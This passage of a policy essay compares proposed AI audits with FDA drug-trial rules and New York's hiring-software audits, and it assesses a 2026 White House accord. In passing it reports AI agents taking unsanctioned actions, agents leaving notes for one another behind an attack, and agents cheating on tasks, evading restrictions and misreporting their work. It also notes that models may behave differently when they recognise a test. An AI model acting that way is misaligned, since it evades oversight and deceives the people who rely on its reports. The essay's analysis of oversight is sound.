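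The clearest improvement is the filter, which Anthropic says blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*, in Tom's Hardware, describes the filter as the fix that ended the standoff. But if Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit, blocking Fable 5 from doing so protects hardly anyone. Anthropic also reports that the government's testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which suggests the old ones had not been the problem.

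The delay may have done more good by giving officials time to protect government systems, which is the reason one of them gave Axios. The June order set a July 2 deadline for several of these tasks, so the controls ended at about the right time. But the White House did not announce its clearinghouse for software flaws, a central part of the plan, until July 14, about two weeks after Fable 5 returned. The government has not said which systems it secured while the model was unavailable.

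The companies and the government also discovered that they had no common way to describe how severe a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting a shared method with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. One criterion would be how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools already allow. By that measure the Amazon finding would probably have scored low, and officials might have asked for a fix without shutting the model down.

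None of this addressed alignment, and within weeks there was evidence that it should have. The AI Security Institute found 19 unsanctioned actions in its July exercises, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6. The US government had just examined and cleared both models. The institute had switched off key cyber safeguards and deliberately given the models internet access, so the risk to ordinary customers was lower than in these exercises. But the US review had concentrated on whether people could misuse the models, while the institute's findings were about actions the models took without being asked.

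These gains came with drawbacks. Ball notes that developers recover much of the expense of training a model in the few months before competitors catch up. If that period lasts three months, Fable 5 lost about a fifth of it to the delay. Customers who had built products on the model lost access overnight. The new filter also blocks more harmless requests in routine programming, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model worse after it came back.

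Ball argues that the delays also reduced safety somewhat, because developers learn how to improve safeguards by watching large numbers of people use their models. Network defenders also went without tools that might have found flaws in their systems. Nobody has published an estimate of either effect, so it isn't possible to say whether the delays did more good than harm.

The reviews probably did little to slow the development of stronger models. *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6* quotes a comment predicting that reviews of this kind will widen the gap between the models companies have internally and those they sell, because training continues while a finished model waits for release. The Hugging Face attack shows why that gap is dangerous. OpenAI's researchers traced the attack back to early May, when agents testing an unreleased model began leaving notes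 for one another. The August framework's reported limits on employees' access could reduce this risk, but only while a model is under review, which lasts 30 days at most.

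## Whether reviewing can produce the missing standards

Dean Ball complained that developers had no standard to meet, but he did not want to wait for a good one. In his June 2026 essay *What Should Be Done*, he argues that people can learn what good AI safety practice looks like only through experience, just as nobody could have designed the cybersecurity industry when software was new. If he is right, the lack of an alignment standard is a reason to start reviewing.

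### Ball's proposal

Ball would start by making it a federal requirement to publish the safety frameworks that leading developers already publish under state law. Auditors would check whether each developer follows its framework and how it controls the use of its own models to build better ones. They would examine the company instead of certifying each model, partly because future models may change daily or differ between users.

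The auditors would be private, but the government would license them. One might specialise in hacking, another in biology and a third in AI systems that do AI research. Ball doubts that a federal agency could offer the salaries and computing power needed to attract the right experts, or be quick enough to invent new methods such as continuous audits that AI systems help to run. He also thinks foreign governments would trust a private auditor more than a US agency.

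Losing its certificate could seriously hurt a developer, even if the law did not require one. The government might refuse to buy the developer's models, or might withdraw the developer's protection from some lawsuits. Insurers might not cover the developer, and banks and hospitals might avoid it.

Ball accepts that his auditors would at first assess each company against its own rules. He argues that the leading developers are best placed to write those rules today, and that there is little time. After a few years, auditors who had worked inside several companies would know which practices succeed and could converge on the best ones. Either they or a government agency could then write a standard for everyone. Apart from his move to OpenAI, Ball has an interest in the idea because he is affiliated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes such private auditors.

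The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) questions the choice of private auditors. There are only about five frontier developers, so government assessors might be faster and more independent than an auditing industry built from nothing. The poor state of the US testing center in 2026 supports Ball on this point, but Congress could fund the center properly.

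Auditors will produce a good standard only if four conditions hold, whoever employs them. They need access to the relevant evidence, or they will base the standard on whatever companies are willing to show them. They need many comparable cases to tell which practices made the difference. They need to find out which faults they missed, or they will keep using the same methods. And they need to be able to fail a client and stay in business, or the "best practice" they agree on may be the most lenient reading of every rule.

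### How drug regulators defined a valid trial

American drug regulators once demanded evidence before they had settled what would count as evidence. After thalidomide, Congress passed the Drug Amendments of 1962, which required companies to show, through "substantial evidence" from "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that a new drug worked. Junod points out in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that the law defined neither "adequate" nor "well-controlled".

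Few companies had been doing studies that deserved either description. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief lawyer, recalled that a company would hand out samples to doctors and collect letters in return. A typical letter said, "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

The 1962 law also required companies to wait for FDA approval, where before they could start selling a drug if the agency had not objected. For several years companies had to guess how to get approval. FDA staff avoided helping plan studies because they feared they could not then judge the results neutrally. Companies learned what the agency wanted mainly from its refusal letters, in which it explained what was wrong with their evidence.

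Congress also made the FDA review the drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone. *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson* (1970), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, describes what followed. In June 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts each. Over two years the panels examined about 4,000 formulations from 237 companies. Working without an agreed standard, they rated about 7 percent ineffective and a considerable number effective, but most received something in between, such as "probably effective", "possibly effective", or effective for only some of the claims on the label.

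The FDA then tried to remove some antibiotics from the market, and courts stopped it. If every manufacturer had demanded a hearing, the agency would have faced at least 1,000 and perhaps 3,500, each probably lasting weeks, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Bentex Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* To avoid this, the FDA finally wrote down what counted as a valid trial. It issued its first rules in September 1969 without asking for comments, and the Delaware court struck them down for that reason. The agency proposed similar rules in February 1970, took comments, and issued final rules on May 8. The manufacturers sued again and lost in October.

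The 1970 rules required five things of a study:

- a clear statement of its objectives
- suitable patients, divided into comparable groups in a way that limited bias
- an explanation of how the researchers observed and recorded results, and how they guarded against bias
- a comparison, for example with a placebo, another treatment or the known course of the disease
- a summary of how the researchers analysed the data

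These rules set out what a study had to contain before anyone should take its results seriously, not how well a drug had to work. The judge noted that a study could satisfy all five and still be wrong. Even the manufacturers conceded that the criteria were sound for new drugs. A first alignment standard could be similarly modest. For example, regulators might refuse to consider any alignment evaluation unless the developer explained how it had chosen the scenarios, compared the model with others in the same scenarios, and estimated how much the model's behaviour had changed because it recognised the test. Laboratories could agree on such requirements long before they agreed on a pass mark.

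The rules made it much easier for officials to refuse. To get a hearing, the maker of an old drug now had to submit at least two positive studies that met the criteria. By the end of 1971 the FDA had dealt with dozens of hearing requests and found sufficient data in none of them. The Supreme Court later approved denying hearings in this way. But the justices warned against doing so where the rules were too imprecise to show whether a submission met them, as a federal appeals court noted in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*. An AI regulator that refused a model under a vague alignment rule could expect the same objection.

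The FDA took until the early 1980s to finish reviewing the old drugs, more than 3,400 of them, according to *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency*. By 1984 it had found 1,051 products, about 30 percent, ineffective. The panels' list was not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but many of the drugs the panels had been unsure about evidently failed once companies had to produce real trials. Patients were still taking some of these drugs more than 20 years after Congress first required proof that they worked.

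### What the drug reviewers did not have to invent

This history only partly supports Ball, because researchers had worked out how to run a good drug trial well before Congress required one. In the late 1940s the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill tested streptomycin against tuberculosis. Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, so his team could justify choosing at random who received it. Random selection stopped doctors from giving the new treatment to their healthier patients, which would have made it look better than it was. Hill published convincing results in 1948, 14 years before the law and 22 years before the rules.

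When the law passed, researchers at other government agencies knew more about good trials than the FDA did. Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA's later ideas about testing in phases also owed a lot to cancer researchers, particularly at the National Cancer Institute. Regulators made scientists' best methods compulsory and added detail, but they did not have to discover how to tell whether a drug worked.

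Having a good method also did not mean that companies would use it. In 1951 one expert estimated that 45 percent of trials still had no control group. The FDA had been reviewing new drugs since 1938, but it could not require controlled trials. Around the start of the Second World War its scientists published an outline of proper trial methods, with a disclaimer that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation". The 1938 law let most drugs through, and more than 20 years of review under it did not make controlled trials normal. They became normal only after a new law let the FDA refuse drugs tested without them.

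Private certification had not produced such standards either. From 1905 the American Medical Association charged manufacturers a fee to evaluate their drugs. Only drugs that passed could carry its seal and be advertised in its journal. This resembles Ball's plan, in which certification is voluntary but valuable. The association's experts removed some exaggerated claims, and the FDA later adopted several of their practices. But the experts had no money to support clinical trials and no authority to require them. In the 1950s the association dropped the seal, and its advertising revenue rose sharply. Under Ball's plan, government licensing might prevent auditors from lowering their standards in this way, provided officials were willing to revoke licences.

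Alignment researchers do not yet have an equivalent of Hill's trial, a method that most of them accept as a fair test of the thing they care about. Drugs also had several advantages that would make such a method easier to find and improve:

- **Measurable outcomes.** Researchers could count how many tuberculosis patients recovered or died. They can count an AI agent's unauthorised actions too, but alignment also concerns what the agent would do in situations it has not met.
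- **Many similar trials.** The FDA could apply a finding about one drug to its copies, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in 1973. Carpenter and Ezell add that the side effects of drugs are often common enough for statistics on large groups to reveal them. A finding about one AI model may not hold for the next.
- **Survivable failures.** Thalidomide was a terrible way to learn, but doctors could trace the harm to the drug and governments could change their laws. People might not get that chance after a failure of the kind Soares fears.

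Drug researchers can also keep patients and doctors from knowing who is receiving the real drug, so that expectations do not distort the results. Hiding a test from an AI model is much harder.

These differences matter less for common misbehaviour. Agents cheat on tasks, evade restrictions and misreport their work often enough for reviewers to count the cases, and the damage is usually limited. Reviewers could plausibly develop standards for these faults in the way Ball describes. They would have much less evidence about whether a model would betray its users only when the stakes were very high, because they might never see a case.

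### New York's audits of hiring software

New York City was the first city to require audits of AI, and the results were poor. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

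The auditor's main task is simple arithmetic. If the software recommends 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the auditor divides the lower rate by the higher one and reports an "impact ratio" of 0.75 for women. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex. This procedure is far more precise than the one Congress gave drug regulators in 1962.

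Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) reported in *Null Compliance* that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 that had posted audits and 13 that had posted the notice to applicants. They could not say how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers have considerable freedom to decide whether it applies to them. The city's rules cover a tool only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it, for instance by counting for more than any other factor. An employer can decide that its recruiters treat the software's score as one consideration among many, and then publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such software, has decided that its software is exempt, or is ignoring the law.

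The law also sets no pass mark. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in American discrimination cases, but Local Law 144 does not require an employer to do anything about such a ratio. Nearly all the audits the students found reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues thought employers' discretion might explain the pattern, since employers with worse results could have decided that the law did not cover them.

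City officials learned little from enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's auditors reported that the responsible city department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The department had also checked 32 companies itself and found one apparent violation. The auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. A clear standard is supposed to prevent officials from reaching such different results when they apply the same law to the same companies.

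So the city had a clear way to measure bias but still gained very little experience it could use to improve its rules. Employers decided who was covered, hardly anyone complained, and no audit result could stop an employer from using its software. AI developers would find it harder to hide that they have a frontier model. But if a law required audits of "high-risk internal uses" and let each company decide which of its uses qualified, developers would have a similar choice.

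### The White House accord

The main US experiment with reviewing before agreeing on standards is now the accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. They were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes four layers of control:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure that they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
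2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and oversees repairs.

The accord explicitly mentions alignment, unlike the June order on hacking ability. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) points out that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as formal self-regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called it only "a start", while the Trump adviser David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

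The companies' first deadline is December 31, when they are to have formed the internal teams, hired the auditors and announced how they will introduce the technical controls. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they also committed to having "minimum internal standards" for those controls by January 31, 2027. They therefore have to hire the auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will apply. Each company also aims to have its board committee meet by January 31 to review its compliance. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the committees may hold their first meetings without any audit results.

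Reviewing AI systems before standards exist need not be a mistake. Good auditors could help write better standards, and the FDA demanded controlled trials eight years before it defined them. However, the conditions that allow reviewers to learn are less favourable for AI than they were for the FDA.

| Condition | Drugs after 1962 | New York's hiring audits | The White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
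| Access | Companies had to submit their studies | Employers decided whether the law covered them | Each company agrees the scope with its own auditor |
| Comparable cases | About 4,000 old formulations, and a steady supply of new ones | 18 published audits among 391 employers | Six companies |
| News of mistakes | Trial results and reports of harm to patients | Two complaints in about two years | Incidents, if someone detects and reports them |
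| Power to fail | The FDA could refuse or withdraw a drug | None | None, unless the company's own board acts |

Auditing six companies can still provide useful experience. Quarterly audits would total 24 a year, and each audit could cover thousands of agents. The accord's promise about hacking also concerns acts that auditors can count. They could compare how many agents each company monitors, what share of planted attacks the monitors catch, and how quickly staff respond. If one company caught 90 percent and another caught 50, the second would have to explain why, and a reasonable minimum might emerge within a year or two.

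The promise to monitor alignment is harder to turn into a standard. An auditor can confirm that a company's alignment monitor runs as intended without learning whether it would detect a misaligned model. The word "intended" also lets the company decide what the monitor should do. The December commitments refer to "internal" standards, which suggests that each company may write its own. However, the signatories have promised to meet regularly and develop shared ones.

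The accord's most serious weakness is that it gives no one the power to fail a company. Drug companies improved their trials because they could not sell their drugs otherwise, whereas a company that dislikes an auditor's finding under the accord answers only to its board, its customers and public opinion. On its own, the accord is more like the outline of trial methods that drug companies were free to ignore. The signatories did acknowledge that it might make sense to turn the commitments into law later, and if Congress does so, the auditors' early work could be as useful as the medical association's was to the FDA.

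### Who would check the auditors

The accord also doesn't say who is qualified to be an auditor, what makes one independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire the firm that designed its controls, or agree on a scope that leaves out its worst risks. Customers might then mistake the favourable report for an endorsement of the whole system.

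Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent reviews of the auditors' work. She runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, so she would profit from rules that favoured such firms. Anyone can check her criticism that the accord leaves these terms undefined, but her remedies deserve more caution. If only accredited firms could do the work, companies might have to turn away research groups like METR, which has found weaknesses in developers' monitoring. Desai herself says audits need both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls.

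OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been planning an organisation that could set such rules. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. In July he called for an American body, funded mostly by the industry, that would test the most powerful systems before release. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays reports that the planned organisation would also set standards for reporting incidents and certify outside auditors. In September, the companies hoped to launch it by early 2027.

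A shared body would help with the shortage of cases because it could compare incidents and audit results across companies. It would also give someone the job of checking the auditors. But the companies under review would probably pay for it, and their competitors distrust it. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. A standard that only the richest companies could afford to meet might protect them from competition whether or not it made their models safer.

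The founders' model is FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA has powers that the AI body may lack: the law generally requires firms that deal with the public to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. The AI companies originally wanted federal oversight too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The companies have not said what enforcement powers the new body would have. A broker expelled from FINRA loses most of its business, but an AI developer that dislikes the new body's verdict could leave unless the body gets some comparable power.
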